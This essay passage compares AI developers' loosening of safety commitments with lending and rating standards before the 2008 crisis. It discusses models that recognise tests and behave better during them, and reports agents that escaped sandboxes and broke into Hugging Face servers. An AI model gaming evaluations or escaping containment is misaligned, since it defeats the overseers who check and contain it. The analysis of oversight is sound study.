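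A less favourable reading is that Anthropic wanted more freedom and cited competition because it was an acceptable reason. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. The change is consistent with Anthropic's complaint that thresholds were ambiguous, but also with a company dropping a rule that was about to become inconvenient. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's sabotage risks, which makes that second explanation somewhat less likely.

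Critics disagreed about how much the old promise had been worth. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi described the company as giving up hard commitments, but thought it more honest to do so openly than to change the policy quietly just before a release. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They were at first rather negative about the revision but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If their doubts were justified, the revision changed Anthropic's likely behaviour less than its wording suggests.

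Anthropic appears to have dropped its pause commitment to match what it expected rivals to do, while the redrawn thresholds look more like honest revision. It acted on a forecast, writing that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Fannie Mae, by contrast, changed its rules after losing about half its market share.

The forecast was also only partly about rivals loosening their standards. OpenAI would be lowering its own standard if it released a dangerous model without the safeguards that its framework requires, but a developer that had never promised any safeguards would have no standard to lower. A company that gives up a commitment because of such a developer is responding to competition, even if no other company has lowered its standards.

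### Later versions and the November delay

Anthropic revised the policy several more times in 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but did not commit it to doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

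Anthropic then used this discretion. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted it, and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that smaller research projects continued, which would let the company make up some of the delay.

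The delay counts against the strongest version of the argument from competition, in which no developer can exercise any restraint alone, but it is less of a problem for the argument Anthropic made in February. A company can plan around a six-week delay, especially if its researchers keep working, whereas the old commitment could have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. Conditions had also changed by November. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had reported in August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

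### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, based largely on public documents. Axios reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

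This is good evidence that loosening was widespread, although the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and many of its reviewers share its concerns. It is much weaker evidence that the companies loosened their commitments in response to each other, because all four may have found the same rules difficult to apply, or their models may have been approaching the thresholds.

Besides Google DeepMind's 2025 reservation about other developers, there is some further evidence from Semafor, which reported around the time of Anthropic's revision that the heads of both companies had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. This view explicitly refers to rivals, but it is a general view about slowing down and does not establish why Google DeepMind changed any particular rule.

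The index is evidence that Meta weakened its pause commitment, but not that a competitor prompted it to. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, and Anthropic came first, with a C+. A company can therefore weaken its pause commitment and still do well on the other things the reviewers grade.

Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, but the reviewers did not include it among the companies that had weakened a pause commitment. A low grade isn't evidence of loosening, because a company can receive one for promises that were always weak. xAI may matter here mainly as a competitor that stricter companies have to consider when deciding whether to keep their own promises.

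### Employees who leave because safety is too weak

Chuck Prince feared that his bankers would leave if Citigroup became more cautious, whereas some AI researchers have left because they wanted more caution. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026 and later spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. More than 100 people attended the protest, held on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Several other prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

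In the matching condition, losing such employees adds to the cost of loosening a standard. Suppose, using invented figures, that following its rivals would save a developer $500 million in profits, while its expected share of any later damage is $300 million. The developer would follow them. But if loosening also drove away researchers whose work was worth $250 million to it, the total cost would be $550 million and it would keep its standard. Employees' objections could therefore protect a standard even where customers don't care about it.

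Amodei thinks recruitment already spreads interest in responsible practices between AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in presenting his company as a good influence, and he gives no figures. The mechanism is still plausible, because a small number of skilled researchers matter a great deal to every leading developer.

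Pressure from employees has limits. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment even though it had recruited many people who cared about safety, and Coxon's resignation did not lead it to restore the commitment. Researchers who mainly want to build the most powerful models may prefer a company that moves faster, as Prince thought his bankers would. Resignations can also weaken later opposition within a company, because the people most likely to object have left. The departures are evidence that employees can push AI companies either toward or away from safety commitments, but they don't show which pressure is stronger.

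### Founders, trustees and shareholders

The head of an ordinary public company who gives up business out of caution may lose the job, as Prince might have if Citigroup had withdrawn from buyout lending. Anthropic's founders are better protected. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, an entity held by its seven co-founders has just over half the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, separately chooses most of the board. Outside shareholders would find it very hard to force a faster release schedule.

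In April 2026, version 3.2 of the scaling policy also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its models, and to approve or reject the reviewers the company chooses. No equivalent body appears in the accounts of Fannie Mae or Citigroup, whose boards had to answer to shareholders.

But this structure protects the founders' and trustees' judgement, whatever it is. The trust already existed in February 2026, and it did not prevent the company from dropping the pause commitment. If the founders believe that falling behind would be bad for safety, their control also makes it easier for them to act on that belief. They still cannot compel anyone to buy new shares or lend the company money, so a developer that needs vast sums for computing has to persuade investors that it will keep up.

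Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement of the November delay, Nolan reported. One morning's price is weak evidence of what shareholders want, especially since rumours of a breakthrough at the company had circulated that weekend. Still, the rise does not support the idea that investors will punish any developer that slows down.

### Safeguards that became stronger

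AI developers differed from mortgage lenders in what they loosened. When a lender stopped asking for tax returns, it immediately made loans it would previously have refused. Anthropic's 2026 revision mostly changed its promises about more capable future models, and Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard then in place.

Anthropic's changes in May 2025 are one partial exception. The company introduced stricter protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, but excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that its new security measures had to stop. It argued that large-scale dangerous use was more likely to come from tricking a model than from stealing it, and did not mention rivals.

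Some safeguards became much stronger over the same period. The May 2025 protections included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says that its scaling policy pushed it to develop them and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also built an automated system to search for ways around its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined, and in October 2026 the company judged that it had met this goal almost three months early.

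Developers have also matched one another's improvements. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside testers with much the same access as employees. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive had said his company would do the same. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted the cost of a greater focus on safety in order to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also commits the company to making a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is significantly better and that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

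Developers seem to find it easiest to match a rival's stronger safeguard when the safeguard burdens them less than a delay would. Admitting evaluators takes staff time and exposes a company to criticism, but the company can keep training models in the meantime. A company that pauses loses time to its rivals, and the four leading companies in the index weakened their commitments to pause.

Amodei's latest proposals give a rough idea of how much competition affects what Anthropic will do alone. He wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Part of the difference may be caution about an untested idea, since he calls the shorter wait an experiment. A company also risks little by proposing a strict law if it doubts that the law will pass. But if he would accept the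 longer wait for Anthropic once it applied to everyone, Anthropic is forgoing most of the extra wait because its rivals are not bound by the same rule.

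## What rivals, customers and outside graders can see

Anthropic's rivals can read about its promised 14-day wait, but they can't see whether it waits. Observability, meaning how well outsiders can see a firm's standards, depends on whether they are looking at its written rules, its practice or the results. A mortgage lender's written rule might require two years of tax returns. Its practice includes how often its staff lend without them, and the result is how many of those borrowers stop paying. Observability also depends on who is looking, because a regulator may have the power to open files that a rival or an investor never sees.

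### What outsiders could see of a mortgage lender

Before 2008, outsiders could see roughly this much of a typical subprime lender:

| Observer | Written rule | Actual practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Clearly, through brokers and loan buyers | Hardly at all | Partly, from data on securitized loans |
| Investors | In summary, in the sale documents | Only through figures the seller supplied | Payment records, which rising house prices flattered |
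| Rating agencies | In more detail | Loan-by-loan figures the seller supplied | The same payment records |
| Regulators | Fully, at firms they supervised | Fully, if they opened the files | The same payment records |

Rivals could see the terms of a loan because lenders wanted them known. A lender that stopped asking for a down payment had to tell brokers, or they would not send it borrowers without savings. The firms that bought loans publicised their terms too. Richard Bitner, a former subprime lender, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*Commission Hearing*, 2010) that investors issued a matrix of requirements for loans covering 95 or 100 percent of a home's price. He said lenders took greater risks because investors told them these risks were now acceptable. His company's average down payment was 10 to 15 percent when it started in 2000, and in October 2005 it made a record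 number of loans with no down payment.

This openness made matching easy. Countrywide could copy any product a competitor offered only because its staff could find out what competitors were offering.

Actual lending practice was much harder to see, even from inside a bank. One channel at Citigroup bought $50 billion of prime mortgages a year, and Richard Bowen's underwriters examined only a sample of them, after the purchase. In June 2006 he found that over 60 percent were defective, meaning that they did not meet Citigroup's own guidelines, and in 2007 the share rose above 80 percent. Citigroup sold most of these loans to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other investors with a guarantee that they met the guidelines, so an investor who had studied the guidelines closely would have been badly misinformed about the loans.

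Bowen's figures count broken rules, but a borrower whose file breaks a rule may still repay. His account of the subprime purchases is more worrying. Citigroup decided whether to buy a pool of loans based on how many its underwriters had approved. Bowen testified that in some pools, many decisions changed from rejection to approval, and the bank then bought the pool. Anyone who looked only at the approval count would have thought the pool was sound.

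Bowen warned his managers repeatedly from June 2006, in emails, weekly reports and committee presentations, and an internal investigation confirmed serious problems. On 3 November 2007, the day before Chuck Prince's last day as chief executive, Bowen emailed Robert Rubin, who chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board, along with the chief financial officer, the chief auditor and the chief risk officer. When the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked Prince in 2010 whether he knew Bowen, he said the name wasn't familiar. If the warnings never reached the head of the bank, investors and rivals were unlikely to learn of them.

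Susan Mills, who ran mortgage finance at Citigroup's investment bank, gave a more reassuring account of her own group at the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing. She said it hired outside firms to check the loans and refused any that broke the guidelines. She and Bowen worked in different units, so both accounts may be accurate. But her group used the guidelines of the lender that had made the loan, so the checks could show whether the lender followed its own rules but not whether those rules were any good. If a lender's rule was to accept whatever income the borrower wrote down, a loan could pass without anyone verifying the income.

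Lenders often could not see how their loans turned out. Patricia Lindsay said that New Century did not know what happened to most of its loans after selling them, unless a buyer demanded that it take one back. She said that a good loan had once meant one that the borrower repaid, but came to mean one that the company could sell.

### Whether the decline was visible in 2006

Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in 2006 everybody, including the rating agencies, knew that lending standards were loose. "They didn't know they were deteriorating, but they knew they were lax," he said. Newspapers had written about loans without proof of income and loans on which the debt grew each month. He thought the decline became clear only in hindsight, once loans made in each half-year began to default sooner and more often than earlier ones.

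Prince had an interest in saying that nobody could have seen the problem, because then nobody at Citigroup could be blamed for missing it. But when the investigator asked whether he would have ordered his traders to protect the bank if he had known in 2006 that the loans were deteriorating, Prince said that a simple yes, though helpful to him, would not be realistic. He said people believed that securitization would keep losses away from the most senior bonds however bad the loans were. On his account, then, a clearer view of lending standards would not have been enough to change the bank's behaviour, because its traders thought other investors would bear the losses.

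His claim about hindsight can be checked against loan records. *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2011) compares subprime loans made in different years at the same loan age. It adjusts for borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loans relative to the homes' value, local unemployment, and changes in house prices after each loan was made. After these adjustments, loan quality fell every year from 2001 to 2007. The 2001 loans had one of the worst records before adjustment and the best after it, because their borrowers had faced high interest rates and slow growth in house prices.

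Rising house prices hid the decline in lending standards. Suppose that 10 percent of a lender's 2001 borrowers and 14 percent of its 2004 borrowers would fall behind if prices were flat. If rapidly rising prices let half of that 14 percent sell or refinance in time, only 7 percent of the 2004 borrowers fall behind, and the lender seems to have become more careful.

Demyanyk and Van Hemert then repeated the exercise using only data available at the end of 2005 and found the same steady decline. So Prince was wrong that it could be seen only in hindsight. An analyst with a large database and some doubts about house prices could have found it before lenders made the worst loans. But he was right that it was easy to miss. According to the paper's 2008 draft, the share of subprime loans with full documentation fell from about 77 percent in 2001 to 62 percent in 2006, and the average loan grew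 from 79 to 86 percent of the home's value, but average credit scores rose over the same period. These recorded changes were too small to explain how badly the 2006 loans performed, which suggests that much of the decline was in things the database did not record, such as how carefully lenders checked borrowers' claims.

The paper concludes that securitizers, who effectively set the rates, were aware to some extent of the growing risk, because the extra interest that lenders charged for a small down payment grew over these years among otherwise similar loans. Yet the overall gap between subprime and prime rates narrowed, so subprime borrowers as a group were paying less for risk while the risk was growing.

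Some of the records were false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that the documents used to sell mortgages to investors misstated the borrower's housing equity in 7 to 14 percent of loans. For example, a family might borrow 80 percent of the price of a house and take out a second mortgage for the rest. If the documents left out the second mortgage, investors would think the family had a fifth of the price at stake when it had nothing. The misstated loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar loans. Securities from every reputable firm in the study contained them. The false statements were probably added after the borrower had dealt with the lender.

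Real Estate Research's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, replied to an early version of the study. It argued that the deception had little or no effect on what investors bought, and so probably did not play a significant part in the crisis. A rough calculation supports the claim about the crisis. If 20 percent of correctly described loans default, then 34 percent of misstated loans do. In a pool where 14 percent of the loans are misstated, the overall default rate rises only to about 22 percent. But this calculation covers only false statements about housing equity. Inflated incomes were also common, and they misled anyone who tried to judge a lender's practice from its files.

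### The agencies that graded the bonds

Few investors could examine thousands of loans, so they relied on the grades of Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and the smaller Fitch. Because issuers paid for the grades, their banks had a strong hand in any argument, especially over collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool other bonds. Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* describes the process:

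1. The bank designs the CDO. It has free access to the agencies' software, so it often knows the likely grades before it asks for them.
2. It sends the plan to one or more agencies and discusses their assumptions with them.
3. If an agency won't give the grade it wants, the bank can change the design, or pay a small fee to end the contract and use another agency.

*Rating Shopping or Catering* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reports that Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, recalled refusing only one questionable deal while he ran its American CDO group. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

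Banks could therefore get inflated grades either by shopping among honest agencies and keeping the most generous opinion, or by getting agencies to relax their standards. Only the second lowers an agency's standards, and it is competitive erosion if the agency would have kept its standards had its rivals kept theirs.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used Fitch's growth to study the effect of a new competitor. As Fitch gained business, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings also became less closely tied to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults. The last two results matter most, because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer.

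Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenged the finding on the grounds that Fitch may have gained the most market share in industries where grades would have risen anyway. After accounting for such differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of grades. Both studies concern ordinary corporate bonds, for which the question remains open.

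The evidence on CDOs is stronger. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses a leading agency's records on 916 CDOs to compare how much of each CDO the agency's model would have allowed in the AAA class with how much the agency approved. The paper's 2009 draft reports that 84 percent of the agency's adjustments enlarged the AAA class, which was on average 12 percent larger than the model implied.

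The largest adjustments went to the CDOs that did worst in the model. For the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6 percent in the AAA class and the agency approved 69.4 percent. In a $500 million deal, that would increase the AAA bonds from $213 million to $347 million. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected things that analysts knew and the model left out, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

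To look for the influence of competitors, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang compared the inputs Moody's and S&P used for the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30 percent on average. Yet in a larger sample, nearly all of the AAA bonds that both agencies graded received AAA from both, because the stricter agency moved towards the more generous one. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA bonds than S&P's, S&P raised its own figure by about 7 percent. Moody's made a similar adjustment of 3.5 percent when S&P's assumptions about the underlying bonds were more generous.

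This is some of the best statistical evidence of matching in the mortgage record, although it concerns the firms that graded the bonds, not those that made the loans. It also suggests how firms can match each other without sharing information. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could selectively tell one what the other had said. The banker had an incentive to report that Moody's was being flexible, but not that it was being strict. Fannie Mae heard about its competitors in the same way, from lenders who wanted it to buy more of their loans.

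Investors paid more for CDOs rated by two agencies, but AAA bonds rated by both defaulted more often than those rated by only one. A second opinion helps only if whoever gives it doesn't adjust it to match the first.

Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, suggested in a 2007 memo that competition might penalise accurate ratings, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). The essay also quotes the complaint that rating quality "has surprisingly few friends". Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded. Making investors pay for ratings would therefore remove only part of the pressure to inflate them.

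### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

The grid for AI developers has one well-lit column:

| Observer | Written rule | Actual practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Published, often with past versions | Only what they learn by trying a released model | Incidents that become public |
| Customers and investors | Published | Only what they learn by trying a released model | Performance at once, harm to others rarely |
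| Outside evaluators | Published | Whatever the developer lets them examine | Test results, which may not match ordinary use |
| Regulators | Published, as California law requires | Whatever the law lets them demand | Incidents that companies report or victims notice |

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework and find deleted sentences, which is how critics noticed the changes to pause commitments. Mortgage investors rarely had such a clear record of how a lender's rules changed.

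Anyone with an account can also test a released model. If a developer removes the filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, a rival can find out within hours by asking such questions. Customers mostly notice safeguards that get in their way. A chemist may switch to a competitor if a model refuses a legitimate question, but one who gets an answer has no reason to wonder what else the model would answer. Mortgage borrowers likewise noticed when lenders asked for pay slips, but didn't see the defaults that these checks prevented.

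Companies do most of the work under a safety framework internally, before they release a model. A company may promise thorough testing without revealing whether the testers had six weeks or six days with the finished model. Outsiders usually can't tell whether staff had already been using the model to write the company's software, or whether a manager approved the release with one test unfinished. Companies disclose some of these things voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it reported finishing a round of tests three days late. But a company that discloses its lapses can look worse than one that keeps quiet about them.

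Bowen found mortgages that broke Citigroup's guidelines even though the guidelines stayed in place, and an AI developer can likewise make an exception to its safety framework without changing the text. The number of loosened frameworks is therefore a poor measure of how far safety practice has loosened. It may overstate the change if companies have dropped promises they would never have had to keep, or understate it if staff under pressure have cut testing short without any change to the framework.

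AI evaluators also face the problem that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A borrower can lie about income on a loan application, but every reader of the file sees the same lie, and an auditor can compare it with a tax return. A closer parallel is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1 percent. If the next version recognises 95 percent of them, they will measure 0.1 percent and may report a tenfold improvement, although the model is as dangerous as before. Rising house prices distorted the mortgage record in a similar way, but Demyanyk and Van Hemert had good data on prices and could correct for them. Evaluators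 would need to know how often a model had recognised a test, which may not be apparent from its behaviour.

Oversight may also weaken as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines how this could happen in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts. The paper divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If all three become harder, outsiders will see less of what developers do, even if no company loosens its rules or hides anything. The tests that a safety framework relies on could become less informative without any change to its wording.

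### Evaluators and their access

Rating agencies depended on issuers for fees, whereas AI evaluators depend on developers mainly for access. An evaluator generally needs the developer to provide a model for testing before its release, and needs people at the company to answer questions about how the company works. The AI Security Institute has public funding and describes its "priority access to top models" as one of its strengths. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents its findings as trends across the field. This helps governments follow the technology but is of limited use to a customer choosing between two developers.

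Companies can't punish evaluators who work from public documents, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers mostly do, by withdrawing access. But these reviewers mainly see the written rules. METR can sometimes see much more because developers have given it inside access.

Evaluators who depend on AI developers for access are probably under less pressure to flatter than rating agencies that depended on banks for fees. A bank needed AAA grades because the terms of a CDO usually made the sale conditional on them, and a generous agency earned money from each deal. An AI developer can usually release a model without any evaluator's approval, so that approval is worth less to it. Evaluators are also easier to do without. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion still had to find another agency, but a developer that dislikes an evaluator's questions may stop answering them. In both cases the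 public may never learn of the unfavourable opinion, since a bank could pay to leave a harsh grade unpublished and a developer can prevent an evaluation from taking place.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned this kind of access. In July some of the company's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

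OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what information they had mishandled. OpenAI also set out its position in an internal memo, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

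The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor advanced AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged it to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

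Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets has good reason to dismiss people who are careless with them, but it could also cite that policy to punish employees for speaking frankly. METR's report came out more than a month before the dismissals, so they did not stop that investigation from reaching the public.

The dismissals could make future investigations less informative, whichever account of them is correct. Evaluators learn much of what they know about a company's practices from its employees, and employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating plainly what staff may tell an evaluator, without discussing the three cases. Bowen's experience shows how much can depend on a single witness. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that his story could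 not have been told without its hearing, which took place long after the loans had failed.

### Faster matching and enforceable restraint

When firms can see what their rivals do, standards seem easier both to lower and to maintain. Countrywide matched its rivals' products quickly because it could see them, but firms can keep an agreement to maintain a standard only if they can see who breaks it.

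A firm can be discouraged from loosening its standards first if its rivals would quickly do the same. In the earlier example of two invented lenders, the first to loosen gains $356 million a year until its rival follows, and then loses $96 million a year. Over three years, loosening first would earn it an extra $164 million if the rival took a year to notice, but would cost it about $250 million if the rival noticed within a month. Faster detection matters most for firms that don't plan far ahead.

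This deterrent works only on a firm that would prefer the standard to survive, or at least expects to lose if it collapses. It did little to restrain subprime lenders that wanted to make the new loans anyway and could sell them within weeks.

Matching a rival's looser terms also requires different information from enforcing an agreement to keep terms strict. A lender that drops its down payment requirement wants every broker to know, so rivals hear about it from the lender, or from customers hoping for the same treatment, and can match it right away. But if a lender has agreed to keep the requirement and secretly makes exceptions, rivals need an inspector to find out. The mortgage market had plenty of information about the concessions lenders offered openly, but very little about whether they kept their promises.

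AI now has a similar imbalance. Developers announce what their new models can do and when customers can use them, so rivals can see how far behind they are. Developers reveal much less about how long they tested a model or what they did with it before release. A developer that holds back therefore can't easily prove it to a rival that suspects it of cheating. Publishing more framework text would not help much.

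Evaluators with an employee's level of access could help with both. They could tell other companies whether Anthropic had waited its 14 days, without revealing anything about the model. But rivals would have to believe the evaluators, and they would have less reason to if Anthropic could remove evaluators for an unwelcome answer. If the evaluators reported that Anthropic had not waited, rivals would have to decide whether to press it to comply or to stop waiting themselves.

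## Delayed losses and who bears them

Weak underwriting cost mortgage lenders very little while house prices were rising, and many of the people who made the loans had collected their fees before the losses appeared. Such a delay hides how far a standard has fallen and gives a firm time to pass the loss on to someone else.

### How rising prices postponed defaults

Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house entirely on credit and pays only the interest. Two years later one of the parents loses a job, and they can't keep up the payments. If prices have risen 10 percent a year, the house is worth $242,000. The family sells it, and the lender records a loan repaid early and in full. If prices have fallen 10 percent a year, the house is worth $162,000, and the same careless loan leaves $38,000 unpaid after the sale, before the cost of agents, lawyers and missed interest.

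The loss can occur even if prices don't fall. If selling costs 6 percent of the price, a family that owes $200,000 on a house still worth $200,000 receives $188,000 and is $12,000 short. With a 10 percent down payment, the family would owe $180,000 and could repay the loan. By the end of the boom, having no down payment was typical among the mortgages behind subprime securities. Their median ratio of debt to home value rose from 90 percent in 2003 to 100 percent in 2006, according to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

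The staff also described the usual explanation of default, which is that borrowers default when they both owe more than the house is worth and lose income. A borrower who loses a job but has equity will sell the house, while one who owes more than it is worth but still has a salary will usually keep paying, to protect a credit score, out of a sense of duty or in the hope that prices recover. While prices were rising quickly, few borrowers owed more than their houses were worth, so lenders could approve many people with unstable incomes and see few of them default.

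Until 2006, only about 1 percent of American mortgages were 90 days or more overdue, and about 1 percent were in foreclosure. By the third quarter of 2009, more than 40 percent of subprime adjustable-rate loans were seriously overdue or in foreclosure, compared with about 5 percent of prime fixed-rate loans. California, Arizona, Nevada and Florida had the most extreme rise and fall in house prices. Just before the crisis, these states had a lower rate of serious arrears than the rest of the country, so a ranking by recent losses would have placed them among the safest. Their rate later rose to nearly 16 percent, twice that of the rest of the country.

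The year in which a lender made a loan mattered for the same reason. Homes behind the 2001 loans gained value for about five years. Those behind the 2006 loans soon lost it, and some of the borrowers had already defaulted by early 2007. The size of this effect is easiest to see if the loans are identical. Suppose prices rise 10 percent a year until the end of 2006 and then fall 10 percent a year, and that every family has the same $200,000 loan and the same job loss after two years:

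| Loan made at the start of | House value two years later | Lender's loss before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $242,000 | None |
| 2005 | $242,000 | None |
| 2006 | $198,000 | $2,000 |
| 2007 | $162,000 | $38,000 |

Demyanyk and Van Hemert adjusted for house prices and showed that loans got worse each year. So a lender that looked only at its losses would have missed both the decline in loan quality and its own dependence on the housing market.

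Loose lending also helped prolong the delay. *Understanding the Boom and Bust in Nonprime Mortgage Lending* (Belsky and Richardson, 2010) describes a loop in which rising prices reassured lenders about weak underwriting, while weak underwriting brought in more buyers and helped push prices up. Competitors' bad loans therefore partly protected a lender's own, but only as long as lending kept growing.

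The bonds that looked safest were the last to show losses. Prince described to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission a chart that Citigroup's board had seen on 31 October 2007. The weakest mortgage bonds on it had lost value by March of that year and the middle grade began to slip in June, but the AAA line stayed almost flat until rating agencies announced downgrades in October. Prince said that over the summer his colleagues had pointed to the flat line as a reason not to panic. They were treating the lack of losses so far as evidence that none would come.

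### Who paid for the failed loans

By the time a loan failed, its originator had usually collected the fees and sold the loan. In 2005 lenders and banks securitized about eight in ten subprime and alt-A loans, and by 2007 about nine in ten, according to Belsky and Richardson.

Originators that promised to buy back loans that failed early kept some of the risk of loss. The promise protected investors against a few bad loans but not against a general fall in standards, because an originator could pay only while it was solvent. Suppose a mortgage company has $50 million of its own money and has sold $5 billion of loans. If 2 percent of them fail early, it must buy back $100 million of loans, and if it can resell them at 70 cents on the dollar, it loses $30 million. If 4 percent fail, it loses $60 million and goes bankrupt, and investors who discover bad loans after that have nobody to return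 them to. New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, after facing demands to buy back far more loans than it could afford.

Banks that kept their loans could still pass on part of the loss, because the government insures deposits. Suppose a savings bank has $5 billion of its owners' money and $95 billion of insured deposits. If it loses 8 percent of the $100 billion it has lent, the owners lose $5 billion, or 62.5 percent of the loss, and the insurance fund pays the other $3 billion. Depositors lose nothing, so they have little reason to ask how the bank checks its borrowers.

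The public bore other losses through government rescues. In 2008 the government helped save the investment banks Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch and bailed out the insurer AIG, but it let Lehman Brothers fail. Belsky and Richardson argue that credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond fails, had multiplied the amount at stake. Two firms can sign such a contract about a bond that neither owns, so a single failed mortgage could cause losses at many firms that had lent nothing to the borrower.

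Many of the people who lost most had no influence on lending standards. Subprime loans were disproportionately common in low-income areas, especially those where minorities lived, although most were made elsewhere. When borrowers defaulted, foreclosures clustered in the same low-income neighbourhoods. A homeowner there could lose money on a house without having taken a risky loan.

### Banks that gain by failing together

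*Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) argues that a bank might take the same risks as its rivals, even if it would lose no customers by avoiding them, because the government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together. A healthy bank can buy a bank that fails alone. When many fail at once, there are too few healthy banks to buy them, and the government does less damage by rescuing some than by closing them all. It may announce in advance that it will rescue nobody, but bankers can work out that it will change its mind.

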